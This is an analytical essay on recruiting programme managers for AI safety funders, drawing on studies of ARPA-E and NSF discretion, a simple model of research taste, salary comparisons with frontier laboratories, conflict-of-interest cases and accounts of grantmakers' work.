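There is better evidence from outside AI safety, though it is about a slightly different question. Most public research funders ask outside experts to score proposals, then fund the proposals with the highest scores. A few let a programme manager decide, and researchers have studied some of these funders.

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research. ARPA-E collects an average of about three outside reviews for each full proposal, but its programme directors can ignore them. The head of the agency makes the formal decision and nearly always follows the programme director's recommendation, much as senior staff seem to do at Coefficient Giving. The study uses review scores for 1,216 proposals submitted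 between 2009 and 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%, and outcomes for 165 completed projects that received $393 million in total.

Since they had the reviewers' scores, they could work out what a conventional funder would have chosen. For example, ARPA-E chose 9 of 74 proposals in a call for electric-car batteries, so they compared its choices with the nine proposals that had the highest average scores. They called a project "promoted" if the director chose it even though its score fell below that cutoff. Across all the programmes, 55% of completed projects were promoted. If directors had ignored the reviewers' views of quality, the share would have been about 69%, so they agreed with the reviewers somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

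Each extra point in a proposal's average reviewer score, on a five-point scale, raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with the 47 expected under strict ranking. Directors seemed to look for at least one reviewer who loved the proposal. When Goldstein and Kearney put the highest and lowest scores into the same regression, an extra point on the highest score added 16 percentage points, while an extra point on the lowest added almost nothing.

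Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers had called "creative", after allowing for the average score. If one reviewer in three used the word, the chance of selection rose by about 13 percentage points. This is weak evidence, since the word was one of 15 tested and appeared in only 2% of reviews.

The promoted projects did about as well as the others on early measures. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to lead to a publication, 2.6 points more likely to lead to a patent application, and 3.1 points more likely to attract private funding or otherwise reach the market. None of these differences is statistically significant, but with only 165 projects the margins of error are wide. The publication figure is compatible with anything from 20 points worse to 9 points better. Projects whose lowest score was unusually low were 14 points less likely to produce a patent application,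 which does count against the directors' judgement. A reviewer who strongly disliked a proposal may sometimes have noticed a real problem.

The roughly equal results could mean that the directors saw merits that made up for the low scores, or that the scores didn't predict early results, in which case nearly any way of picking from below the line would have done as well. Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent relation between scores and outputs among funded projects, which fits both explanations. To tell them apart, you'd need to know what happened to the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected, and the paper has no data on those. The paper also grew out of a consulting job for a review of ARPA-E, and Kearney works with an investment firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E funded.

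Research on the US National Institutes of Health is less favourable to discretion. Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness (2020) studied one of its fellowships for postdoctoral researchers and found that reviewers' assessments were better than staff's discretionary choices at predicting who would go on to an independent research career. Picking people early in their careers is close to what AI safety funders do when they support individuals, so this is a useful warning. Other studies of the agency, summarised by Goldstein and Kearney, reach conflicting conclusions about how well reviewers' scores predict publications and citations.

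### Small grants with no outside review

The US National Science Foundation went further than ARPA-E by letting its programme managers award small exploratory grants without outside review. The scheme made 4,972 awards worth $284 million between 1990 and 2006. Wagner and Alexander (2013) evaluated it in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* by interviewing managers, analysing citations and surveying more than 4,000 grantees, 80% of whom replied.

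They linked more than 10% of the projects to transformative results. In one case from the early 1990s, a researcher wanted to detect genetic material by passing it through tiny pores in a membrane. No refereed paper had yet suggested using this to sequence DNA. The programme manager saw that it might make sequencing far cheaper, and the work founded an active area of research.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that wants more grants of this kind, overstates the evidence when it cites the 10% figure to call the scheme "wildly effective". Wagner and Alexander started from projects that the grantees or the managers themselves had identified as important. They also had no control group, so we don't know what share of ordinary grants would have passed the same test.

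The evaluation's less well-known figure for follow-up proposals may be more informative. Among grantees known to have submitted a regular proposal afterwards, 73% had won funding and 9% were still waiting, while at most about a quarter of all reviewed proposals succeeded in 2005. So outside reviewers often came to agree with the manager's choice. This isn't a clean test, because people whose projects failed were less likely to apply again, and the small grant paid for preliminary results that would strengthen any application.

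The evaluators also found that many successful projects developed through conversations between a manager and a researcher. Sometimes a manager would suggest a small grant for one promising part of a proposal that reviewers had rejected or probably would reject. Mendel describes the same kind of steering, and these examples come from a public agency with no stake in recruiting AI safety grantmakers.

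Most managers made little use of this freedom. A 2001 review found that the scheme took up about 0.6% of the agency's operating budget, when the rules allowed 5%. Wagner and Alexander treat the high success rate as a sign of caution, since riskier grants should fail more often. The pattern continued under the scheme's successor. According to the Good Science Project, a group that campaigns for better research funding, *Science* reported in 2014 that many programme officers were uncomfortable approving grants without outside reviewers. Discretion doesn't achieve much if managers are afraid to use it or aren't rewarded for taking good risks.

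### How much of this applies to AI safety?

Giving programme managers discretion seems to make sense in AI safety. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) argues that the ARPA model suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies. Panels of outside experts work best when a field agrees on what good work looks like, but AI safety researchers often disagree about this.

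But the same disagreement makes it harder to find out whether a manager uses discretion well. The manager of an energy programme can set a target for the cost of a battery and check whether anyone reaches it, but there is no comparable measure of whether an interpretability project made a future AI system safer. Papers and citations are easy to count, but a manager could do well on both by funding fashionable work that doesn't help.

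ARPA-E's directors also had more help than most AI safety grantmakers get. They read several outside reviews, and the applicants' replies, before departing from the scores. The study therefore supports letting an expert overrule reviewers, but it doesn't show that an expert can do without them. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the law that created the agency also lets directors recommend ending projects that fall short, so good results from the projects they promoted may partly reflect good management after selection.

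The stakes of each decision also differ. The National Science Foundation's exploratory grants averaged less than $60,000, so a mistake cost little, whereas a grant of $1 million or more to start an organisation risks much more.

The most important gap is that these studies compare managers with reviewers rather than with other managers. Goldstein and Kearney heard in interviews that some directors liked to mix safe and risky projects while others preferred risk throughout, but they couldn't measure the effect because each director had made too few decisions. Nobody seems to have measured how much better the best programme managers are than average ones, in AI safety or anywhere else.

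### A rough model of what taste is worth

Without such a measurement, a simple model can still show how much might depend on one person's judgement. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real funder.

Suppose the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution, and a manager rates them all and funds the top 10%. Let r be the correlation between the ratings and true quality, so that r = 0 means guessing and r = 1 means perfect judgement. The funded proposals' ratings average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, but their true quality averages only 1.755 × r because the ratings are imperfect. That is 0.53 standard deviations at r = 0.3 and 1.05 at r = 0.6.

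The benefit of a higher r depends on how much more valuable the best projects are than the rest. If each standard deviation of quality makes a project about 2.7 times as valuable, the manager with r = 0.3 gets 1.6 times as much value from a budget as someone picking at random, and the manager with r = 0.6 gets 2.5 times as much. If each standard deviation multiplies value by 7.4, the figures are 2.5 and 4.7. So doubling r is like increasing the budget by half in the first case and nearly doubling it in the second. On a budget of $30 million a year, even the smaller increase is about $15 million.

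The ARPA-E data give some indication of r. The spread of scores that Goldstein and Kearney report suggests that two reviewers' scores for the same proposal correlated at only about 0.2. If the reviewers were equally good and agreed only because they both detected true quality, each one's scores would correlate with true quality at about 0.45. If they also shared prejudices, that correlation would be lower. This estimate is crude, and full-time programme managers who talk to applicants may well do better, but it suggests that 0.3 to 0.6 is a sensible range to consider.

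Choosing well matters less when a funder can afford to support most of the proposals it receives. If it funds half of them instead of a tenth, raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 only moves the average from 0.24 to 0.48. AI safety may be heading this way if money is growing faster than the supply of good proposals.

Better proposals help regardless of how many the funder accepts. If a manager with r = 0.4 funds the top 10%, the funded proposals average 0.70. Doubling the number of equally good applications, while making the same number of grants, raises this to 0.83. Improving every proposal by half a standard deviation, through a better call or better advice to applicants, raises it to 1.20. Nobody knows whether a good manager can improve proposals by that much. But if Mendel's account of his work is even roughly right, most of his value probably came from sourcing and steering, which a hiring test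 would not measure if candidates only ranked finished proposals.

### Whom to hire second

Suppose a funder with one manager wants another. If the two are equally good judges, both rate every proposal, and the funder averages their ratings, the correlation with true quality becomes r√(2/(1+ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. The table shows the results for a funder that starts with a manager at r = 0.4 and still funds the top 10%.

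| Who rates the proposals | Correlation with true quality | Average quality of funded proposals |
|---|---|---|
| The first manager alone | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| With an equally good manager who makes the same mistakes (ρ = 0.7) | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| With an equally good manager who makes unrelated mistakes (ρ = 0.16) | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| With a weaker manager (r = 0.3) who makes unrelated mistakes (ρ = 0.12) | 0.47 | 0.82 |

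A second manager with the same outlook adds very little, and less than a somewhat weaker judge who makes different mistakes. Even if that judge had r = 0.25, they would add about as much as the like-minded manager. This gives some support to the critic of Coefficient Giving's team. A funder could disagree with the critic about the hard parts of alignment and still think that someone with reasonable judgement who takes them seriously would be a useful hire.

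That condition matters because a manager with different views can still make the combined ratings less accurate. Averaging in someone who rates proposals at random would cut the correlation from 0.40 to 0.28, which is worse than leaving the post empty. In this example, a manager with independent views needs an r of about 0.19 to help, unless the funder knows to give their ratings less weight.

Averaging also requires two people to read every proposal, which the table doesn't take into account. A small team may do better to divide the work by subject. Suppose a manager has r = 0.6 in their own area and 0.3 in another of the same size. Covering both alone, they would fund proposals averaging 0.79. Adding a specialist with r = 0.6 in the other area would raise this to 1.05, and each of them would read only half of the proposals. This is essentially the colleague's argument for hiring people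 who know neglected areas. However, each area would then depend on one person, so the funder may lose much of its ability to judge proposals in that area when that person leaves.

Averaging managers' scores may be the wrong rule when a few projects produce most of the value. It penalises proposals that one manager loves and another dislikes, which are the kind that ARPA-E's directors tended to rescue. A funder that hires someone with a different outlook should probably let them make some grants without their colleagues' agreement, because otherwise the new manager's most distinctive ideas will be the first to be rejected.

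Such a person is hard to recognise. A team could ask finalists to rate old proposals without seeing what the team decided, then compare their ratings with those of the current managers. Low agreement might mean either a fresh perspective or bad judgement, so the team would have to look at the reasons for each rating and, where results exist, check who was right. If the current managers rely on instinct, they are likely to see good taste in the candidates who agree with them, and so to hire the second manager who adds least.

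## How far does pay fall short of the frontier laboratories?

The people funders most want as programme managers could often earn far more at a frontier laboratory. The midpoint of Anthropic's salary range for alignment researchers is about twice that of Coefficient Giving's range for a mid-level technical grantmaker, and Anthropic also gives its staff shares. But the gap varies a lot between laboratories, and it's unclear how many good candidates turn funders down because of it.

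### Advertised pay

Laboratories rarely employ grantmakers, so the best comparison is with what they pay safety researchers. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* asks for a doctorate or equivalent research experience. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* has a higher minimum salary but doesn't require previous work on safety, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) has a lower minimum salary than either. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* covers most of the company's alignment topics. Google DeepMind's vacancies range from *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026), which requires two years of engineering experience, to the much more senior *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*.

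METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, competes for the same researchers but has no shares to offer. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* is a job running its tests. In the UK, the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* gives the pay scale for its technical staff. ARIA's *Technical and Translational Lead* (2026) is closer to a grantmaker's job, because the person hired will help run a £20 million funding call within Safeguarded AI, ARIA's AI safety programme.

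| Employer and post | Date | Annual pay | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety: Senior Program Associate | November 2025 | $126,000–171,000 | Benefits |
| Associate Program Officer | November 2025 | $172,000–234,000 | Benefits |
| Senior Program Officer | November 2025 | $212,000–287,000 | Benefits |
| Coefficient Giving, other catastrophic-risk teams: Senior Program Associate | May 2026 | $152,000–189,000 | Benefits |
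| Associate Program Officer | May 2026 | $205,000–254,000 | Benefits |
| Program Officer | May 2026 | $225,000–280,000 | Benefits |
| Senior Program Officer | May 2026 | $257,000–320,000 | Benefits |
| OpenAI, alignment | Undated | $295,000–500,000 | Shares, possible bonus |
| OpenAI, agent safety | Undated | $380,000–500,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI, alignment oversight | May 2026 | $250,000–445,000 | Shares, possible bonus |
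| Anthropic, alignment science | March 2026 | $350,000–500,000 | Shares |
| Google DeepMind, frontier safety | June 2026 | $174,000–253,000 | Shares |
| Google DeepMind, senior staff | Undated | $262,000–365,000 | Shares, 25% target bonus |
| METR, evaluations | 2026 | $286,000–503,000 | Benefits |
| AI Security Institute, technical staff | Undated | £65,000–145,000 | Pension worth 29% of base salary |
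| ARIA, technical lead | June 2026 | About £105,000 | Benefits |

Coefficient Giving's figures slightly overstate salary, because they include a retirement contribution of up to $23,000 in the 2025 round and $24,500 in the 2026 round. Someone at the top of the 2025 range for senior program officers would get about $264,000 in salary. The best candidates may get more than the table suggests. Coefficient Giving told technical candidates that exceptional people could earn "materially higher" sums, and encouraged anyone worried about pay to apply anyway and talk to its recruiters.

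Between the two rounds, the minimum for each shared job title rose by 19–21% and the maximum by 9–11%. The rounds covered different teams, but the technical team pays more for a strong background in AI research, so you'd expect its ranges to be higher, and the difference probably reflects a general pay rise. An earlier copy of the same Anthropic vacancy offered $315,000–340,000, and the top of that range has since risen by 47%.

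The middle of Anthropic's current range is $425,000. Depending on the round, that is $196,000 to $222,000 above the middle of Coefficient Giving's range for associate program officers, and $137,000 to $176,000 above the middle for senior ones. The gap is very small for Google DeepMind's ordinary research posts. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* post has the same range as the frontier safety post and a target bonus of 15%. With the bonus, the middle of the range comes to about $246,000, roughly what a senior program officer on Coefficient Giving's technical team would get. A researcher who turned down that offer to join the funder would give up little besides the shares.

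METR is a nonprofit that lives on donations, yet it can pay its technical staff much more than Coefficient Giving's published ranges, so those ranges are at least partly a choice. METR promises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and this seems roughly true. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listing offers researchers $250,000–450,000, and in March METR (2026) advertised for an infrastructure engineer at $286,000–429,000.

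The gap is proportionally larger in the UK. Anthropic has advertised alignment research jobs at £250,000–270,000 plus shares, about two and a half times the salary of ARIA's technical lead. The most senior technical staff at the AI Security Institute get £145,000 and a pension contribution of about £21,600.

The pay of ARIA's programme directors is harder to establish because its September 2026 advertisement doesn't give a figure. ARIA pays everyone in an incoming group the same, so that they feel like "equal peers". ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) gives median pay of £92,925 for all staff and a 75th percentile of £140,000. Programme directors are presumably in the top quarter, so they would earn £140,000 or more.

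### What shares add

The vacancies don't include the value of the shares, which may be worth more than the salary. Companies usually hand them over in instalments, often over four years, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. Suppose a researcher joins with $800,000 of shares, spread evenly over four years, and the shares quadruple in value. Leaving after two years would mean giving up $1.6 million, on top of any cut in salary. An extra $300,000 a year from a funder would replace only $600,000 of that over the remaining two years.

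This makes it much harder to hire people who already work at a fast-growing laboratory than people deciding whether to join one. Current employees compare the funder's offer with shares at today's price, while prospective employees compare it with shares whose future price nobody knows.

After Anthropic's stock-market debut, many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so some are rich on paper but still depend on their salaries. If they left, they would normally keep the shares they had already earned, but they would have to live on lower pay until they could sell, and the price might fall before then. Once they can sell, early employees may be able to work for a funder at almost any salary, though recent recruits will still have most of their shares left to earn. Funders may therefore find it much easier to recruit experienced people from Anthropic in 2027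 than in 2026.

Some laboratory employees who would leave for altruistic reasons may instead stay and donate. Anthropic makes this more attractive by offering to match some gifts of shares. An employee who gives away $300,000 a year could fund a grantmaker's entire position. But if grantmakers are scarcer than money, a capable grantmaker would often do more good by taking the job than by paying for someone else to do it.

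### What would it cost a funder to pay more?

Suppose a funder must pay a candidate $300,000 a year above its normal rate to hire them, and the post would otherwise stay empty for a year. If the new grantmaker awards $30 million in grants that year, the extra pay equals 1% of that sum. The extra pay is worthwhile if delaying the grants by a year would reduce their value by more than 1%.

Whether delay loses that much value depends mostly on when very powerful AI arrives. If the funder can earn 5% by investing the money, and there is a 10% chance each year that AI progress makes the grants useless, waiting a year reduces their expected value by about 5.5% (1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945). With a 2% chance, waiting increases it by about 3%, and the funder shouldn't pay anything extra to avoid delay. These probabilities are illustrative, but anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years will find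 that the 1% test is easily met.

The calculation overstates the case for higher pay in several ways, though. Leaving the post empty also saves the normal salary. If that is $250,000, a year's delay would have to reduce the value of the grants by 1.8% for the hire to be worthwhile. Some of the $30 million would also be granted without the hire. And if the new grantmaker's colleagues expect the same rise, the cost multiplies. The table shows how much value a year's delay must destroy to justify the extra $300,000, both for the new grantmaker alone and if three colleagues get it too. These figures ignore normal pay.

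| Grants that depend on the hire | New grantmaker only | New grantmaker and three colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3% | 12% |
| $30 million | 1% | 4% |
| $100 million | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The colleagues' pay rises have some value, since they may stop someone leaving. If delay costs 5.5%, higher pay looks worthwhile in all but one case.

The funder also can't tell which candidates would have accepted the normal salary. If only one in four of the people it hires at the higher rate would otherwise have refused, it spends $1.2 million for each hire gained by paying more, and the break-even point on $30 million rises from 1% to 4%. So the case for higher pay depends a lot on how often candidates refuse because of pay.

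Another argument for paying more doesn't depend on delay. If an extra $300,000 gets the funder a better manager than its second choice, that person only has to make $30 million of grants 1% more valuable to justify the expense. Under the rough model of research taste in the previous section, the difference between two managers could be far larger. But the funder has to be able to tell which candidate is better, and paying more doesn't help with that.

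The field gains less from a hire than the funder does. Someone who leaves METR or a laboratory's safety team to become a grantmaker leaves a gap there. If funders and nonprofits mainly outbid each other for the same people, salaries rise without much more work getting done.

### What limits pay?

Fairness among colleagues is probably the most immediate limit on pay. ARIA pays its incoming programme directors equally, so it can't offer much more to an AI specialist with a laboratory's offer in hand than to a biologist without one. Coefficient Giving already pays more to people in the San Francisco Bay Area and people with strong technical backgrounds. An extra $300,000 would create a much larger gap, more than doubling the pay of most associate program officers. The governance team moved about as much money as the technical team in 2025, and its staff could reasonably ask why they are paid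 half as much.

US law doesn't cap charity salaries, but it forbids public charities from paying insiders, such as senior executives, more than their services are reasonably worth. An insider who is paid too much can owe a 25% tax on the excess, and 200% if they don't correct the overpayment. Private foundations have their own, generally stricter rules. A public charity can protect itself by having independent board members approve the pay, compare it with pay for similar work elsewhere and record their reasons. The comparison can include companies, so laboratory salaries would count if the jobs are similar enough, but it might be hard to show that recommending grants resembles training models. Charities also owe a 21% tax on most pay above $1 million.

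These rules may not apply directly to most American grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, which typically employs its US staff through a limited liability company that isn't a tax-exempt charity. The company presumably has more freedom over salaries, although a charity that pays it for services still has to pay a reasonable price. Staff with student loans, however, are unlikely to qualify for the federal scheme that forgives the loans of people in public service.

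Public bodies face tighter pay controls, but they have found ways to loosen them. Nearly half of the AI Security Institute's maximum salary of £145,000 is a "technical allowance" on top of a base salary of £74,605, and the posts sit outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff. But the allowance can't keep up with pay at the laboratories. The maximum was already £145,000 in the Institute's older advertisement, *Research Scientist*, which offered a lower base salary and a larger allowance.

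ARIA has more freedom over pay. According to ARIA, a remuneration committee advises the board on programme directors' pay, while the secretary of state sets the chief executive's. The highest-paid director received £425,000–430,000 in 2025–26, including performance pay, so the government will approve high salaries for some jobs at ARIA. Paying every programme director that much would probably be harder to defend.

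High pay may attract people who are interested mainly in the money. Most candidates for a $500,000 grantmaking job will say they care about AI safety, and the funder can't easily check. A funder can reduce this risk by advertising normal pay and discussing more only with candidates who have done well in its tests. Coefficient Giving may do this with exceptional candidates. Low pay also affects who takes the job, because it favours people with savings or without children, and people who couldn't get an offer from a laboratory.

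### Is pay the main obstacle?

Coefficient Giving's May 2026 hiring round drew 1,500 applications, so its salaries don't put off applicants in general. But most of those applicants probably didn't have an offer from a laboratory. Governance generalists often choose between funders, think tanks and government, and Coefficient Giving's pay looks good among those options. The gap with laboratory pay matters mainly for the few people who could do well in technical research.

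Those people give up more than money, since Jake Mendel found that most of them would rather keep doing research. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) offers some evidence of how much scientists value doing research. Stern studied biologists who received several job offers after their postdoctoral research. He compared the offers each person received, rather than offers made to different people, because the best scientists may get both higher salaries and more freedom. He found that employers who let scientists pursue and publish their own research tended to offer less money.

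Stern's data suggest that scientists will take a pay cut to do research, but a funder asks them to take one and give up research. Matching a laboratory's salary might therefore not be enough for someone who loves research, though a smaller rise might be enough for someone who is tired of it. The data cover biologists, not AI researchers, and don't show how much salary people would give up for influence over a whole field, which is the main attraction of grantmaking. A candidate who values that influence enough may not need any extra money.

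Laboratories' own vacancies also suggest that higher pay alone doesn't solve the recruitment problem. OpenAI offers at least $380,000 for its agent safety post, yet welcomes applicants who have only recently realised that safety matters. It may think that strong engineers can learn what they need to know about safety. But if OpenAI struggles to find experienced safety researchers at that salary, a funder offering the same would probably struggle too.

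Laboratories also want the judgement that funders need. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes a safety role concerned with AI systems that help build more capable versions of themselves. Someone with unusually good research taste can now use it at a laboratory, where they can stay in research and earn much more.

No funder appears to have published a survey of why candidates decline its offers. A funder could easily ask each person who declines what else they were offered and whether they would have accepted at a higher salary. Some people may prefer to cite the work rather than the money, and the survey would miss everyone who never applied. A funder could also advertise one technical post at METR's rates and see whether more people good enough for the job reach the final stage. This would cost about $300,000 in extra pay,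 a small sum for an organisation that hopes to give away about $1 billion a year.

### Moves from funders to laboratories

Several prominent people have moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder and used to run it, joined Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote some of the funder's best-known research on AI risk, announced his move later that year in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Neither case is strong evidence on whether higher salaries draw grantmakers away, because Karnofsky had been an executive and had already left the funder, and Carlsmith was mainly a researcher.

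Even a few such moves can create conflicts of interest for the people who stay. A governance grantmaker who is planning an independent scorecard of AI companies, and hopes to work at one of them in two years, might choose a more lenient design without noticing why. People who leave also know which projects a funder rejected and what it privately thinks of its grantees.

Hiring from the laboratories creates a similar problem. A former laboratory employee may bring useful knowledge but also own several million dollars of shares, which could lose value if the policy grants they make succeed. Coefficient Giving requires staff to list their financial interests, which reveals the conflict but doesn't remove it. The funder could ask new staff to sell or donate the shares as soon as they are free to.

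The clearest recent case is Matt Clifford, who in 2022 became founding chair of ARIA, a public funder. The part-time post pays £25,000–30,000 a year. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and planned to keep the ARIA post. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the responsible government department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed safeguards with ARIA. Clifford would step back from any business where a conflict could arise, including ARIA's dealings with Anthropic under its commercial licence for the company's technology.

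The safeguards didn't satisfy Parliament. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reported that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford announced his resignation on 7 September, five days after starting at Anthropic. He said he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. At the government's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while it looked for a successor. Onwurah welcomed the decision but still wanted to see the assessments behind the original approval. Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper.

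Clifford didn't choose ARIA's projects, and a chair can leave the room for a few decisions about one company. A programme manager with a stake in a frontier laboratory might have to withdraw from a large part of the job, because much of an AI safety programme concerns the laboratories' models or depends on access to them.

A funder can't realistically cut every connection to the laboratories, because it would then know much less about AI. ARIA lists Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among its external advisers, and its board includes the chief AI officer of Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company. A funder could instead bar departing managers from joining a laboratory for, say, a year, but it would probably have to pay them for that year. If it paid each of them $250,000, that would add roughly $60,000 a year to the cost of a manager who stayed for four years. The restriction would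 also make the job less attractive to people who might want to go back to research.

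## How do researchers become programme managers?

A researcher can become a programme manager without having made a grant. No degree prepares people for the job, and 80,000 Hours quotes Ollie Rodriguez, formerly of Longview Philanthropy: "grantmaking is more like a skill than a path". People pick up parts of the skill as researchers, founders, investors or recruiters, and funders have to work out who has enough of it.

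### Applying to Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving used a single application for three levels of seniority in its 2025 technical round. It defined relevant experience broadly, as any in which someone spent a significant share of their time thinking, talking or reading about technical AI safety. At the upper two levels, work in other professions could substitute for some of this experience.

| Post | Typical experience, mainly in AI safety | Typical experience, partly from elsewhere |
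|---|---|---|
| Senior Program Associate | 0.5–2 years | No separate route |
| Associate Program Officer | 2–4 years | 0.5–2 years in AI safety and at least 3 in other professional work |
| Senior Program Officer | At least 5 years | At least 2 years in AI safety and at least 6 in other professional work |

At Coefficient Giving, a research master's degree on alignment could be enough for the most junior post. Published safety research wasn't required, but it mattered most for the senior posts. The funder also wanted people who had thought carefully about where catastrophic risks come from, could discuss technical work competently, and knew when to stop investigating.

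Applicants to Coefficient Giving sent a CV and answered questions on a form. The advertised deadline was 24 November, but Jake Mendel's recruiting post gave 1 December, so Coefficient Giving had presumably extended it. It said that it might use AI to help with the first screening, but that a human would review every application. It planned to invite the stronger candidates to a paid work test in mid-December, and to tell them then which level it was considering them for. The test would take 6 to 8 hours and was due in early or mid-January. Interviews would follow in late January or early February, with offers in February.

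The process takes about three months from deadline to offer. Someone with a secure job can wait that long, but a researcher whose fellowship ends in December may have to accept something else first. Coefficient Giving also told applicants that it couldn't give feedback in the early stages, even on work tests. This saves staff time, but applicants who narrowly fail the test don't find out what to improve, and they are some of the likeliest candidates for the next round. Writing a few sentences of feedback to each of the ten best rejected applicants would probably be worth an afternoon of staff time.

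The technical team has also hired privately. Its head at the time recruited a colleague that way in early 2023 and considered private rounds much less work than public ones. But a private round mostly reaches people the team already knows, so the team is more likely to hire someone who makes the same mistakes as its current managers.

### What can seven hours show?

Someone who took an earlier Open Philanthropy work test as a student remembers exercises such as forecasting, in which he had to reason through a question and give a number. Tests of this kind can show whether a candidate finds the weak point in an argument, knows how uncertain to be and writes clearly. These skills matter because a programme manager's written recommendations have to persuade senior staff to spend millions of dollars. But the tests can't show whether a candidate picks projects that turn out well, because the results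 take years to emerge.

A funder could test candidates on old proposals whose results it already knows, but a short test would be noisy. In the rough model of research taste used earlier, a weak judge's ratings might have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality and a strong judge's 0.6. If each spent half an hour on each of 14 proposals, the weak judge would score higher nearly one time in five. Reducing this to one in twenty would take about 40 proposals, or 20 hours per candidate. These estimates also assume that the funder knows exactly how good each proposal was, but it has results only for the ones somebody funded.

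A funder could test how well candidates steer applicants by staging a mock call in which a colleague plays an applicant with a dull but fixable plan. It could test their judgement about people by asking about a case like one that 80,000 Hours describes, in which an applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at their staff, but they have since had anger management training and get on with their new team. There's no right answer, but it's a bad sign if a candidate never asks to speak to the new team.

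References may be more informative than either exercise. 80,000 Hours lists several signs of good judgement about people, including having hired staff who did very well or having made introductions that led to successful work. The candidate made these decisions years ago, so the results are already known.

### How ARIA chooses

ARIA puts more emphasis on whether candidates can invent a programme. According to its *How we found our new Programme Directors*, ARIA held recruiting events in the UK, Boston, San Francisco, Copenhagen and Geneva in summer 2024. That September it asked applicants what they would do with £50 million to achieve a step-change in human progress. More than 300 people applied within a few weeks, and ARIA hired eight.

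Senior staff at ARIA held the first interviews. They asked candidates for an important scientific idea that might sound irrational, and for a version of their own plan so ambitious that they'd be embarrassed to say it aloud. Outside experts then joined a technical interview tailored to each candidate's field. Finally, the shortlisted candidates met for a day of short talks and group exercises, so ARIA could see how they responded to each other's ideas.

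The outside experts solve a problem that small philanthropic teams also have. A team that needs a specialist because none of its members understand a subject can't properly check a candidate's knowledge of it. The £50 million question is a good test of active grantmaking, though it probably favours people who are good at pitching. ARIA reduces this risk by treating the answer as a sample of the candidate's thinking, and new directors work out their actual programmes in their first months.

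ARIA also added a criterion for this group, the ability to connect technical ideas with practical uses, because it had often seen this ability in the first directors it hired. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because those directors' programmes were still young and ARIA couldn't observe how the people it had rejected would have done.

### Mendel's move from research

Before he joined Coefficient Giving, Mendel spent most of his time on unusual ideas in theoretical mathematics. He worked mostly on whatever interested him, and he slept and worked at random times, often in random places. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, written about a year after he started, he says that he now has a manager, a team and plenty of work that has to get done. He doesn't expect to put his name on a paper in the foreseeable future.

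He was surprised by how much technical work he still does. Coefficient Giving has many generalists but few technical specialists, so his colleagues try to use the specialists' time carefully. On large grants he works with generalists, which leaves him free to consider whether the research agenda is promising. He also reads papers, goes to conferences and argues with researchers about their work. He has little time for finer technical details, but he finds that high-level strategy satisfies much of the same curiosity.

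He also got more freedom than he had expected. His manager keeps pushing him to take on bigger projects, and he thinks this has made him more ambitious. He enjoys seeing the results, such as a conference talk by someone who wouldn't have been there without his grant.

Mendel was recruiting when he wrote this, and people who tried the job and hated it don't usually write such posts. His arrangement also depends on the team having enough generalists. If it hired four more specialists and no generalists, each specialist would have to spend more time on boards and budgets. Still, his account should reassure researchers who assume joining a funder means giving up technical thinking altogether.

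### What researchers have to learn and put up with

Julian Hazell, who was also trying to recruit people, is franker about the drawbacks. He warns that grantmakers have a broad remit, rarely get to know one subject deeply and must often defer to others. He says anyone who wants to spend six months on a single question should probably do something else. He has had to learn quickly about subjects including American tort law, hiring problems in the EU and the difficulties laboratories have monitoring deployed models. This sounds less attractive than Mendel's experience, perhaps because Hazell worked on governance, where most grantmakers are generalists.

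The work is also mostly invisible. A researcher can point to a paper, but when a grant succeeds, few people outside the funder know who recommended it. Grantmakers also have to turn down people who care deeply about their projects, which Hazell found especially hard when the real reason was a lack of staff time. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they thought they had warned a grantee about poor performance, but the grantee was shocked when the grant wasn't renewed.

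Hazell also mentions a few smaller problems. A badly worded email from a funder can carry more weight than its author intended. Donors sometimes rule out grants that a programme manager would like to make. Some applicants are dishonest, though he met fewer than he expected.

Several of these problems help explain why some strong researchers are unsuitable. Mendel doesn't say what disqualified the ones who looked good on paper, but one likely weakness is focusing too much on the idea and too little on the person. According to *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, a post by someone at the Long-Term Future Fund, personal factors, such as how well the applicant suits the project, are usually why funders reject projects within their remit. A researcher used to reviewing papers, where the work is already done, may not be good at predicting whether an applicant will complete a project.

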